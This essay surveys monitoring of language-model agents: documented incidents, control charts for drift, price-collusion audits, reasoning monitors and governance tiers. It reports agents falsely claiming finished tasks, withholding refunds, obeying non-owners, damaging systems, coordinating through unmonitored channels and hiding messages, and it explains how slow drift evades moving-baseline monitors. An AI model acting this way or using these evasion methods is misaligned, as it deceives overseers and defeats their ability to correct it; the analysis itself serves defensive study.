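*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) was a study designed to provoke failures in language-model agents. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, files, a command line and memory that persisted between conversations. Some requests were ordinary, and others were attempts to manipulate the agents.

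The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, damaged the systems they ran on and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted this.

Many of these failures began with someone trying to cause one, so they are closer to misuse than to emergent behaviour. The false reports of success and the spread of unsafe habits are more like the other incidents. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate what can go wrong, so the study cannot show how often an agent doing its ordinary work would fail in the same way.

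### Separating coordination from misconfiguration

All of these cases were tests on real systems or training runs that interacted with them. None came from ordinary commercial use. The table lists the cases in which one agent influenced another, and separates what people had arranged from what the agents did.

| Case | Contact with real systems | What people had arranged | What the agents did together |
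|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unintended | Unsolvable tasks, and a shared service that did not keep agents apart | Shared discoveries, assigned work, vetoed plans and took risks for one another |
| German wiki | Apparently unintended | Tests on which agents could gain by cheating | Exchanged advice and helped one another after moderators deleted pages |
| AISI | Open internet allowed, contact with people unforeseen | Some faulty instructions and no live monitoring | Left offers of help and reused one another's accounts |
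| *Agents of Chaos* | Deliberate, within a laboratory | Broad access, and researchers trying to cause failures | Passed on unsafe practices |

In the Hugging Face case, a misconfiguration can explain how agents were able to reach one another, but not why hundreds of them divided up work when they did. OpenAI corrected one mistake in early July by closing the first message board, but agents were exchanging messages again within about a day of the tests' restart. Agents could communicate through any service that lets many of them both read and write, so removing such services one at a time is a slow way to keep them apart.

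Sharing a model may also have made coordination easier. Wijk and colleagues were surprised that agents immediately understood messages too terse for an outsider to follow. They suggest that the agents shared a background because they were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. The trading agents that react alike to the same news are also similar to each other, but here the similarity helped agents communicate as well as act in parallel.

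### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable rate for such incidents. METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, had counted 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October, all of which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The two lists may overlap, and neither includes the number of times agents worked without incident. AISI sees no clear indication that agents outside testing behave as its agents did.

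Agents deployed for customers usually have more safeguards than the agents in the July tests had, so the tests probably overstate how often a single agent would attack an outside system. But OpenAI and AISI kept detailed records of what their agents wrote and did. An ordinary company may record much less, and could therefore miss an unrequested action that a laboratory would eventually find.

Public information about the known incidents is also limited. Only 24% of the disclosures on Manifold's list fully explain the cause, and 12% identify the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as the first action. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident ten days after the attack began, but 70 days after an agent left the first note asking others for help.

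## Why gradual change is noticed late

OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so part of that delay came from how people responded. Drift, a slow, cumulative change in behaviour, is harder to catch. Each step lies within normal variation, so drift can go unnoticed even when the monitor works as designed and somebody reads every alarm.

### The control chart

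Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, developed the control chart for factories about a century ago. The chart compares each new measurement with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It raises an alarm if the measurement falls outside this band:

μ − kσ to μ + kσ

The number k sets the sensitivity. With k = 3 and normally distributed noise, a measurement falls outside the band by chance 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 observations. A lower k catches smaller changes but gives more false alarms.

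Whoever sets up the chart must also choose the baseline. A fixed baseline comes from an initial period, such as the first 200 days, and never changes. A moving baseline covers the most recent observations, such as the last 200 days, so it changes as the process does.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It refuses 10% of them on average, and the daily figure varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then the average starts to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, a hundredth of that standard deviation.

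With a moving 200-day baseline, the observations in the window are about 100 days old on average, so the baseline's mean lags about 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 points behind the current average. The drift also spreads out the observations, which adds (0.02 × 200)² ÷ 12 = 1.33 to the noise's variance of 4 and raises the estimated standard deviation to √5.33, or about 2.3. The upper limit is then 6.9 points above the baseline's mean, but only about 4.9 points above the current average. Noise exceeds 4.9 points on about 0.7% of days, so the chart raises an alarm about once in 145 days, compared with once in 370 days without drift.

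After 1,000 days the agent refuses 30% of requests. The average has moved by ten times the daily noise, and the shop has had about seven alarms instead of the three expected by chance. Most of these alarms probably ended by the next day. A manager who kept a record might notice that almost all of them were for high refusal rates, whereas false alarms should be split about evenly between high and low rates.

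With a fixed baseline, the upper limit stays at 16%. The average takes 300 days to reach it, but noise would probably set off the first alarm after about three months. However, the chart would look the same if fraudsters had started sending more false claims and the agent was right to refuse them. The shop could reset the baseline after every change it considers legitimate, but frequent resets would turn the fixed baseline into a moving one.

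A drift ten times as fast would trigger alarms on the moving chart within a few weeks. But if nobody acted, the alarms would stop, because once the steep trend filled the whole window, it would widen the band until no day fell outside it.

Better statistics help up to a point. If the manager fitted a straight line to the 200 days in the window, its slope would be about eight times its standard error, so the drift of 0.02 points a day would be obvious. This test would also miss a drift of 0.002 points a day, but at that rate the refusal rate would take 27 years to rise by 20 points. If the shop measured hourly and the rate rose by 0.002 points an hour, the test would still miss the drift, and the same rise would take only about 14 months. Even when the test detects a rise, it can't show whether the agent or the customers have changed.

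### Learning agents and slow adversaries

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried both baselines on a simulated group of five language-model agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents answered 50 questions from memory and by asking one another. The answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, as they would for a question about today's weather. Agents that kept their first answers soon got only about 20% of these ten right, no better than guessing, so the agents had to keep learning to be useful. The researchers condensed the changes in the group's answers into a single number and plotted it on a control chart.

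When the baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, normal learning moved the number out of the band and caused repeated false alarms. A moving 200-step baseline avoided most of them. The researchers then made one agent adversarial. From step 400, it answered a growing share of the other agents' questions with a planted phrase, up to 75%. The chart with the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row when this increase took 10 steps, but the number mostly stayed within the band when it took 800.

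The slow change also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the fast change, when it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

Helm and colleagues also proved that, with a moving baseline, any shift up to a certain size can be made slowly enough to keep the alarm rate arbitrarily close to the ordinary false-alarm rate. As in the refund example, the chart responds to how much changes within one window, and that amount shrinks as the same total change is spread over more windows. The proof assumes that enough agents are compromised, and that the measurements are independent with a constant average when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not meet the assumption about measurements.

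A fixed baseline catches an adversary that changes slowly, but it also flags legitimate learning. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate change and still catch every adversary. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, catches some drifts that the simple chart misses, but it also needs a baseline. A moving baseline absorbs the drift, while a fixed one lets legitimate change add to the running total.

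The conjecture is plausible for monitors that have access only to measurements, because good and bad causes can produce the same measurements. It is less certain for monitors that also have access to an agent's reasoning or tool use. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain in that case but call this an open question. The theorem covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the pace of change. Unintended drift is not paced to avoid detection, so some of it will be fast enough to catch.

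### Nothing to compare with

An outside standard would help to distinguish legitimate change from drift, but often nobody has one. In the simulated pricing markets, researchers could calculate the competitive price because they had written the demand formula. A driver in Germany can compare a petrol station only with others nearby, and that comparison won't show a rise in margins if all the stations have raised theirs.

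According to Reid and colleagues, the German field study found that margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competing stations after the stations adopted pricing software. The economists could compare them with stations that didn't use the software. If every station had adopted it in the same month, the economists could only have compared margins before and after, and changes in fuel costs, taxes or demand could also have affected the difference.

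The sellers can see their own margins, but they have little reason to investigate good results. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most agent failures, usually benefits the firm running the agent at its customers' expense. The same problem arises inside a single business. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an owner who watched only Claude Opus 4.6's bank balance would have seen a record result and no sign of the refunds the model had withheld.

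### Each firm sees only its own agent

A change can be too small to notice in any one firm's data but obvious in data from the whole market. Suppose 100 firms each measure their agents' behaviour with a daily noise of 2, and the behaviour of all the agents shifts by 0.8. In each firm's data, the shift is less than half the noise. If the firms pooled their data and their noise were independent, the noise in the average would be 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2, a quarter of the shift.

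Pooling helps much less if the agents respond to the same events. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two firms' noise, the noise in the average is about 0.66, and the shift is only 1.2 times that. Shared models and data therefore make a common shift both more likely and harder to see in the pooled figures.

Reid and colleagues call this lack of an overall view the "population-scale monitoring gap". Their example starts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a risk assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents that read the posts. They then imagine agents from many companies reading such a post, with some acting on it or passing it on. Each company would see at most a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service. Planting instructions is misuse, but an honest mistake could spread the same way and would be just as hard for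 any one company to see.

### Agents that pass their tests

A company can test every agent separately and still miss what they do together. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents. One is that a component's test results still predict its behaviour once it is combined with others. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack on a pair of models, the figures are a poor guide to how ordinary teams of agents behave, but the same principle applies to them.

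Even tests of the whole assembly do not reveal small effects, because its behaviour varies too much from run to run. Richard and colleagues report that the effects claimed for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation.

Another of the eight assumptions is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a military agent maintains a picture of activity at sea and hands it from one watch to the next, along with its own earlier inferences, which it does not label as inferences. The software version has not changed, so no rule requires a new test, but the agent now acts on a memory that no tester has examined. The review relies on public documents, and armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret.

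Tests are also much smaller than deployment. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Some behaviour appears only when many agents are active at once, such as the surge in queries from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. A test with a few cars could hardly have revealed that.

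The length of a test also matters. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of "goal drift" by Arike and colleagues, measured how far language-model agents moved away from their instructions over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. The study also found evidence that agents become more inclined to continue existing patterns as their record of the task grows, an effect that a short test would miss.

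### Getting used to small deviations

People can see a deviation and stop regarding it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, the engineers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, in effect moving their baseline.

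Supervising agents creates similar conditions. Richard and colleagues describe an officer who approves an agent's proposals to reassign military units. The agent determines how many proposals arrive, and the officer has the least time to review each one when events move fastest. This is also a thought experiment, but they cite decades of research on other automated systems showing that people who only monitor a machine are slower to notice its failures, and that they pay less attention the more reliable the machine is.

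The approval rate rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking, so people can't tell from it which has happened. Reid and colleagues add that tired reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the output long before they miss any particular failure.

In June 2026, OpenAI decided not to stop a run in which agents were exchanging messages. Staff may have misjudged the danger because they had become used to odd behaviour in tests, or for some other reason.

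Agents themselves can treat earlier deviations as normal. In a simulated stock-trading task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to their instruction to maximise profit, even under pressure to do something else. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from that goal, they often drifted the same way. A company that replaces a model with a better one and gives it the old model's notes could therefore pass on the drift too.

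A shared record can cause a whole group of agents to persist in a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies use real computers and email accounts. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people had noticed the mistake early and repeatedly told them that there was no list. The mistake persisted because it remained in the agents' shared files and memories.

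### Measuring an agent's drift

A company can track drift by asking people whether an agent still sounds right. But *Measuring What Persists* (2026) calls such ratings a lagging indicator, because the behaviour has already been changing for some time when raters notice. The paper argues that the field lacks an earlier indicator.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. They fall into four groups:

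| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 30% | Similar answers to equivalent questions |
| Use of tools | 25% | Which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination between agents | 25% | How often agents agree, and how many messages a handover takes |
| Limits of behaviour | 20% | Length of answers, new kinds of error, and how often people intervene |

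The first 20 interactions serve as a fixed baseline. The index covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. In Rath's simulations, a milder decline, to below 0.85, appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems in those simulations succeeded at 51% of tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones.

These results come from a model of how agents might behave, so they depend on its assumptions and do not establish how fast real agents drift. The index is also a weighted average of many measures, so it is better suited to detecting a general decline than a single dangerous change. For example, if an agent that pays suppliers began sending money to different accounts, this might affect only the measure of tool settings, which carries a third of the 25% weight for tool use. Even if that measure fell from 1 to 0, the index would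 fall only to about 0.92. If all three measures of tool use fell to 0 and the rest stayed at 1, the index would fall to 0.75 but not below it.

Watching each measure separately avoids this problem but causes more false alarms. With k = 3, twelve independent measures would produce a false alarm about once a month for each agent, and a company with 1,000 agents would get about 32 a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring and found that making thresholds stricter to account for repeated testing greatly reduced false alarms but often missed more real drift. One widely used detector gave frequent false alarms when it compared fewer than about 200 records at a time. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a baseline built for the wrong sample size produced false alarms about 90% of the time. Engineers who receive that many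 alarms may start to ignore them and dismiss a real deviation as another false alarm.

### When there are early signs

A monitor can give early warning if something harmless changes before something harmful does. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) tested this in a simulation. The agents' decisions first shifted among permitted categories, and prohibited decisions became common enough to count as a violation only later. A monitor that tracked the whole pattern of decisions gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for one that counted only prohibited decisions. Both had false-alarm rates of at most 5%. But the early shift was built into the simulation, so the result shows how to use such a sign, but not how often one appears in real drift.

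*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety rule later, based on the kind of task and the agent's current state. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A larger share of its alarms would be false in ordinary use than in a test with many violations. If one run in 100 led to a violation, 10,000 runs would produce about 95 correct alarms and 1,170 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be real. Checking 13 runs to find one violation may be worthwhile if the agent controls large payments, but probably not if it sorts emails.

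Some agents fail without useful warning. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested agents that predict what they will observe next and treat growing prediction errors as a sign of trouble. At some strengths of drift, fragile agents failed before any internal monitor could respond. The monitors also missed disturbances that swung evenly in both directions. CUSUM, a change-detection method, gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the prediction errors already varied in ways the method does not allow for.

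Another possible sign is that disturbances in a feedback loop take longer to fade, which happens as the loop gain, G, approaches 1 from below. With a gain of 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to less than 5% of its original size in five rounds. With 0.9 it takes 29 rounds, and with 0.99 about 300. Ecologists have looked for this effect, called critical slowing down, in lakes that may be close to collapse.

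An observer does not need to know the gain to see its effects. If a random shock with standard deviation s arrives in every round, the deviations from normal have a standard deviation of:

s ÷ √(1 − G²)

Suppose a feedback loop carries a fraction G of each round's deviation into the next, where G is the loop gain, and each round adds an independent random shock with standard deviation s. If G is below 1, the deviations have a long-run standard deviation of s/√(1 − G²), which is about 1.15s when G is 0.5, 2.3s when it is 0.9 and 7.1s when it is 0.99. The correlation between one round's deviation and the next equals G, so it rises as well. In a market of trading agents, prices that swing more widely and take longer to settle after news could therefore be a sign, before any crash, that the loop gain is approaching 1.

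The same signs can have other causes. A run of unusually large shocks also widens the swings. The refund example has no feedback loop, yet the slow drift raises the standard deviation measured over 200 days from 2.0 to about 2.3 and makes successive days appear correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.25. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would find both signs in an agent that was nowhere near a tipping point.

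A real failure can also occur without these signs, because critical slowing down can be seen only if the gain rises gradually while somebody is measuring. If a shared emergency rule makes thousands of agents sell at once, the gain may jump from well below 1 to above it. The AWS failure of October 2025 also had no such warning signs, because it began with a race condition.

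## Monitoring methods and what each can see

A control chart can show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is harmful, and it can miss a change that is slow enough. Most other monitoring methods look for a particular kind of harm. Many come from competition economics, because regulators were searching for human cartels long before software set prices. What a method can detect depends largely on its data, which may be public prices, a seller's private records, an agent's written reasoning or its contacts with other agents.

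### Screens for prices and bids

A screen is a statistical test that searches prices or bids for patterns common in cartels. A regulator can often run one without the sellers' cooperation because the screen needs no access to their software.

The simplest screen compares prices with an estimate of the competitive price. A regulator needs cost and demand figures to make that estimate, and if it underestimates a shop's costs, a competitive price will look excessive.

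Variance screens avoid this problem. Cartel members often keep their prices steady and close together, partly because frequent changes would make cheating harder to spot. The usual measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose three builders bid £92,000, £101,000 and £110,000 for a contract. The standard deviation is £9,000, or about 9% of the mean. If they bid £100,000, £101,000 and £102,000 instead, the ratio is about 1%, and a regulator would have more reason to look into the bids.

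Idowu and colleagues report that electricity regulators routinely check bids for this kind of compression and for sudden, lasting changes in price behaviour. Public procurement authorities increasingly use machine learning to find suspicious bids, including signs that firms are taking turns to win. Some models trained on one country's data have also worked in other countries. Investigators can use an alarm to decide where to look more closely, but it does not prove that a cartel exists.

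Pricing agents make variance screens less reliable. Most pairs of Q-learning programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues settled on different prices or on a repeating cycle, so their prices might not show the low variation that these screens look for. Competing sellers with steady costs, however, would keep their prices steady. Sellers that use the same model or data feed may charge similar prices for that reason alone.

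Even an accurate measure of the price level does not show how sellers would react to a price cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to set prices. One version learned against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each version with a copy of itself. In the runs they examined most closely, both pairs charged slightly more than the monopoly price and had a profit gain of 96%, so a screen based on price levels would not have distinguished them. But sellers in the first pair ignored a price cut, while those in the second matched it.

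### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu found this difference with a more precise audit based on the forced price cut of Calvano and colleagues. They copied a running market, including every agent's history and notes and the random numbers the models would use. In one copy, they forced a seller to cut its price for one round. Any later difference between the copies came from the cut, apart from some noise in running the models.

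Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the auditor lowers one price to 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the altered copy but 1.81 in the untouched one, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. A smaller response may be innocent, because even a seller that only maximises its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's cut. The auditor therefore looks for a response above that level and checks whether the cut lost money for the seller that made it.

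Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with a cut about 1.3 times as large, which supports the view that they punish undercutting. Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices without further training, and only one punished undercutting. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

The result of an audit can depend on the size of the price cut it tests. Sellers trained against an undercutting rival left cuts of up to 5% profitable but made cuts of 20% unprofitable, so an auditor who tried only small cuts would have found no enforcement. Results also varied between training runs, with only four of nine producing sellers that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

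A regulator could rarely copy a real market this way, because it would need every seller's software and a good model of the customers. Commercial language models also add noise. Without any forced cut, two copies that used OpenAI's online service gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, compared with 94% to 98% on the researchers' own system. Many repetitions can average out this noise. A company could more easily audit its own agent this way before release, using likely competitors' models as rivals.

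### Regret audits

A regret audit needs only one seller's records. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, start from the idea that a competing seller charges roughly the most profitable price, given what its rivals are charging. Regret is the extra profit per round that the seller could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

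Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of one unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p in that round. The replacement rule, σ, might be "charge £60 whenever you charged £66". The calculation keeps the rivals' prices unchanged.

In the paper's example, with prices multiplied by 100 to make them easier to follow, two sellers offer competing products. Each customer values each product at between £0 and £100, with all values equally likely. Seller 1's cost is £10 and seller 2's is £20. If they competed, they would charge about £50 and £55. Instead, seller 2 always charges £66. Seller 1 can recognise the quarter of customers who value both products at £50 or less, and charges them £30 and everyone else £66.

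The table shows what seller 1 would earn from each group at three possible prices. All amounts are averages over all customers, so they can be added together.

| Group and actual price | Profit at £30 | Profit at £60 | Profit at £66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value customers, charged £30 | £2.00 | £0 | £0 |
| All other customers, charged £66 | £10.84 | £17.11 | £15.80 |

Seller 1 earns £2.00 + £15.80 = £17.80 per customer. If it kept the £30 price but replaced £66 with £60, it would earn £19.11. Its regret is therefore £1.31, and the audit would flag it if the permitted limit were lower.

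A simpler kind of regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging everyone the same price. The best single price of the three, £60, earns £17.11. Because seller 1 earned more than that, it would pass the simpler test while overcharging three-quarters of its customers. Hartline and colleagues therefore require calibrated regret, which evaluates each price separately.

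The auditor also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the seller's program sometimes picks other prices at random and records the probability of each. If it charges £60 in 2% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at £60 as 50 sales, which gives the right total on average. The estimate is noisy when a price is rare, so the audit may need many rounds. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) lets sellers avoid some prices altogether, but the auditor then assumes the highest regret that fits the data. A language-model agent that settled on one price would give an auditor little data on what it would have sold at others.

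Sellers that keep prices high by punishing price cuts fail the audit, because regret includes the immediate gain from a cut but not the losses from retaliation. If both sellers in the market studied by Calvano and colleagues charge 1.78, either could earn about 0.032 more in a round by cutting its price to 1.61, so each has a regret of at least that much. A program that has never discovered the better price also fails. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the audit identifies both bad algorithms and collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies its rival's last move. Regulators could therefore act on Q-learning programs that charge high prices without first determining why they do so.

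### High prices that pass a regret audit

A seller can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a price of 1.78 from both sellers would be competitive if each unit cost about 1.35 to make. The true cost is 1, so an auditor who accepted any cost up to 1.35 would find no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang confirmed the problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers. The sellers' estimated regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely but low when the auditor allowed far too wide a range of costs. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

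A seller can also pass if it ignores information that would have led it to charge less, because the auditor sees only the information that the seller's prices reveal. In the example above, the auditor could identify the overcharge because seller 1 charged customers different prices.

A seller can pass the audit even if the whole market is not competitive, because the best response to an overpriced rival may be a high price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which prices rise when one seller uses a low-regret algorithm and the other learns to exploit it. The audit works best if every seller has to pass, since low calibrated regret for all of them pushes the market towards a competitive outcome. A pass also covers only the period the auditor examined, and the same program could behave differently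 against new rivals.

A regret rule also faces a legal objection. American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement before finding sellers liable for collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a 1988 opinion by Judge Breyer, who doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A regret rule would come close to requiring that of pricing software. Hartline, Long and Zhang reply that low-regret algorithms already exist, so sellers could comply at little cost. That is persuasive for a simple pricing program, but less so for a firm with a good reason to look ahead, such as avoiding a price war it could not survive.

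### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A regulator might hope to find evidence of collusion there, or at least to catch agents whose reasoning does not match their behaviour. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this in simulated markets over runs of 300 rounds, using nine language models in markets with two sellers and eight of those nine in markets with three.

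The researchers checked the agents' reasoning in two ways. First, in the two-seller markets, they had another model list the causes and effects that each agent mentioned, such as an effect of the competitor's price on the agent's own sales, and compared the list with statistical tests of which quantities helped to predict one another. With three sellers, they compared only which rivals an agent mentioned with which sellers' prices helped to predict which others'. Second, they compared the intentions that agents expressed with whether they priced above or below their rivals.

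With three sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gain, 36%, followed by GPT-5 with 27%. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, with an overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet. Across all runs, accurate reasoning was not significantly related to collusion. With two sellers, the two Claude models' stated intentions matched their prices more closely than any other model's did.

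The two-seller profit gains may be too high. The paper gives a competitive profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but its stated market settings produce about 0.223 and 0.337. If Lee and Park used the listed figures to calculate their scores, GPT-5's profit gain should be about 30% instead of 56%, and Sonnet's about 79% instead of 98%. Both would still be well above the competitive level. The three-seller figures do not have this problem.

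The experiment is good evidence that agents can reason honestly and still charge high prices, so a monitor that looks only for mismatches between reasoning and actions will miss some collusion. It is weaker evidence against monitoring reasoning at all, because Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone. The open-source models, most of which priced below the competitive level, never used cooperative language. Searching for such language might therefore have worked fairly well in this experiment, though it might stop working if someone trained the agents to avoid it.

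Sonnet's low overlap score may also come partly from the method. In a three-seller run shown in the paper, Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. When prices hardly move, a statistical test can find little evidence that one seller's price affects another's, even if the agent would react strongly to a price cut. The forced-cut audit can test for that reaction directly.

### Checking a price before it takes effect

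A monitor can also act before the agent's decision reaches customers, whereas a warning in the prompt, such as the one Garra tested, leaves the agent free to choose any price. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three kinds of oversight in a simulated two-seller market. The first only logged what the agent did, the second gave it one chance to revise its price, and the third could veto the price.

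No method worked best for every model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while a request for revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices past it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three methods. The veto had the larger estimated effect in the study, lowering an index of excessive pricing by 0.89, compared with 0.46 for revision. But a company that relied on those estimates alone could choose the wrong method for its model.

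The agents' notes suggest that DeepSeek treated the overseer's price cap as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude wrote about the competitive price as though it had discovered that price in the market.

Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured form in which they disclosed their strategy. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and sometimes even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The structured form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed how an agent had interpreted the rule. A firm would therefore also need to check prices, and to repeat the comparison whenever its provider changed the model.

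### Monitoring contacts between agents

An interaction monitor records which agents exchange messages, how often and through which services. OpenAI intended each agent in its July tests to work alone, so even one message was a warning sign. When agents are supposed to cooperate, the monitor needs a baseline of normal contact. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, most of which may never communicate, so a cluster of new links can be easier to notice than a rise in the total number of messages.

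A message monitor must cover the channels the agents use. OpenAI's agents left their messages in a service meant for distributing software, where a monitor of ordinary chat would have missed them. Agents can also hide messages inside ordinary text, as in experiments cited by Idowu and colleagues. Monitoring messages cannot detect tacit collusion, because the sellers send none.

An overseer agent can read far more messages than a person can, but it may adopt the viewpoint of the agents it watches, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did with the Hugging Face records. An overseer based on a different model might do this less often, but it could still misunderstand messages that the agents understand.

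Idowu and colleagues propose whistleblower agents and leniency for the first agent that reports collusion. Leniency works on companies because they want to avoid fines. The truck maker MAN, for instance, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. A platform would have to build an equivalent incentive into its agents' rewards. If it rewarded reports too generously, agents might learn to make false ones.

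*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier, somewhat like a car's number plate, lets others link an agent's actions to one another and trace them to whoever is responsible for the agent. Without one, a website may be unable to tell whether ten suspicious requests came from one agent or ten.

Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could make a small change to a sanctioned agent and release it as a new one. Linking the identifier to the responsible company would make this evasion less useful. But an agent that exceeds its task might not show its identifier. The AISI agent that used several invented identities also shows how easily one agent can appear to be many.

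Shared logs would help investigators trace events across companies, but they can also reveal prices and strategies to competitors. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one of the two sellers could not see the other's past prices, so pooling sellers' data could make collusion easier. A regulator or another neutral body would therefore have to hold the logs and limit what sellers could learn from them.

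### Who has the access and authority to monitor

A monitor is of little use to someone who cannot get the data or act on an alarm. The table shows who has that access and authority in each of Reid and colleagues' three governance tiers.

| Tier | Example | Who can observe the agents | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own claims-processing agents | The insurer can log every action and message | The insurer can change or stop every agent |
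| Federated governance | Agents from several companies in one marketplace | The operator can log activity in the marketplace, and each company can inspect its own agent | The operator can exclude an agent, and each company can stop its own |
| Open environment | Agents that meet through public websites and services | Each company or website has only part of the record | Each can act only on its own agents or service |

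Companies in a marketplace can agree in advance to use identifiers, keep logs and accept audits, but their interests may still conflict. For example, an operator that earns a percentage of every sale has some reason to tolerate high prices.

In an open environment, nobody has the authority to set such conditions for everyone. A website can record what an agent does there, but not its instructions or where it goes next. The company running the agent can read its reasoning, but not that of the other agents it interacts with. Even if every company were willing to share its records, nobody has a complete list of the companies involved or the agents they run. A regulator can still screen public prices, but this may not reveal which agents caused a suspicious pattern, and some of the companies may be outside its jurisdiction.

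A company with full control can still fail to use it. OpenAI controlled all the agents in its July tests but took nine days to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the agents had moved from a system OpenAI fully controlled into one run by another company.

### Tests before release

Hartline, Long and Zhang doubt that regulators can rely on testing pricing software before release, because tests can cover only a small share of the situations it might face. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. Language-model agents pose a similar problem because they sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation.

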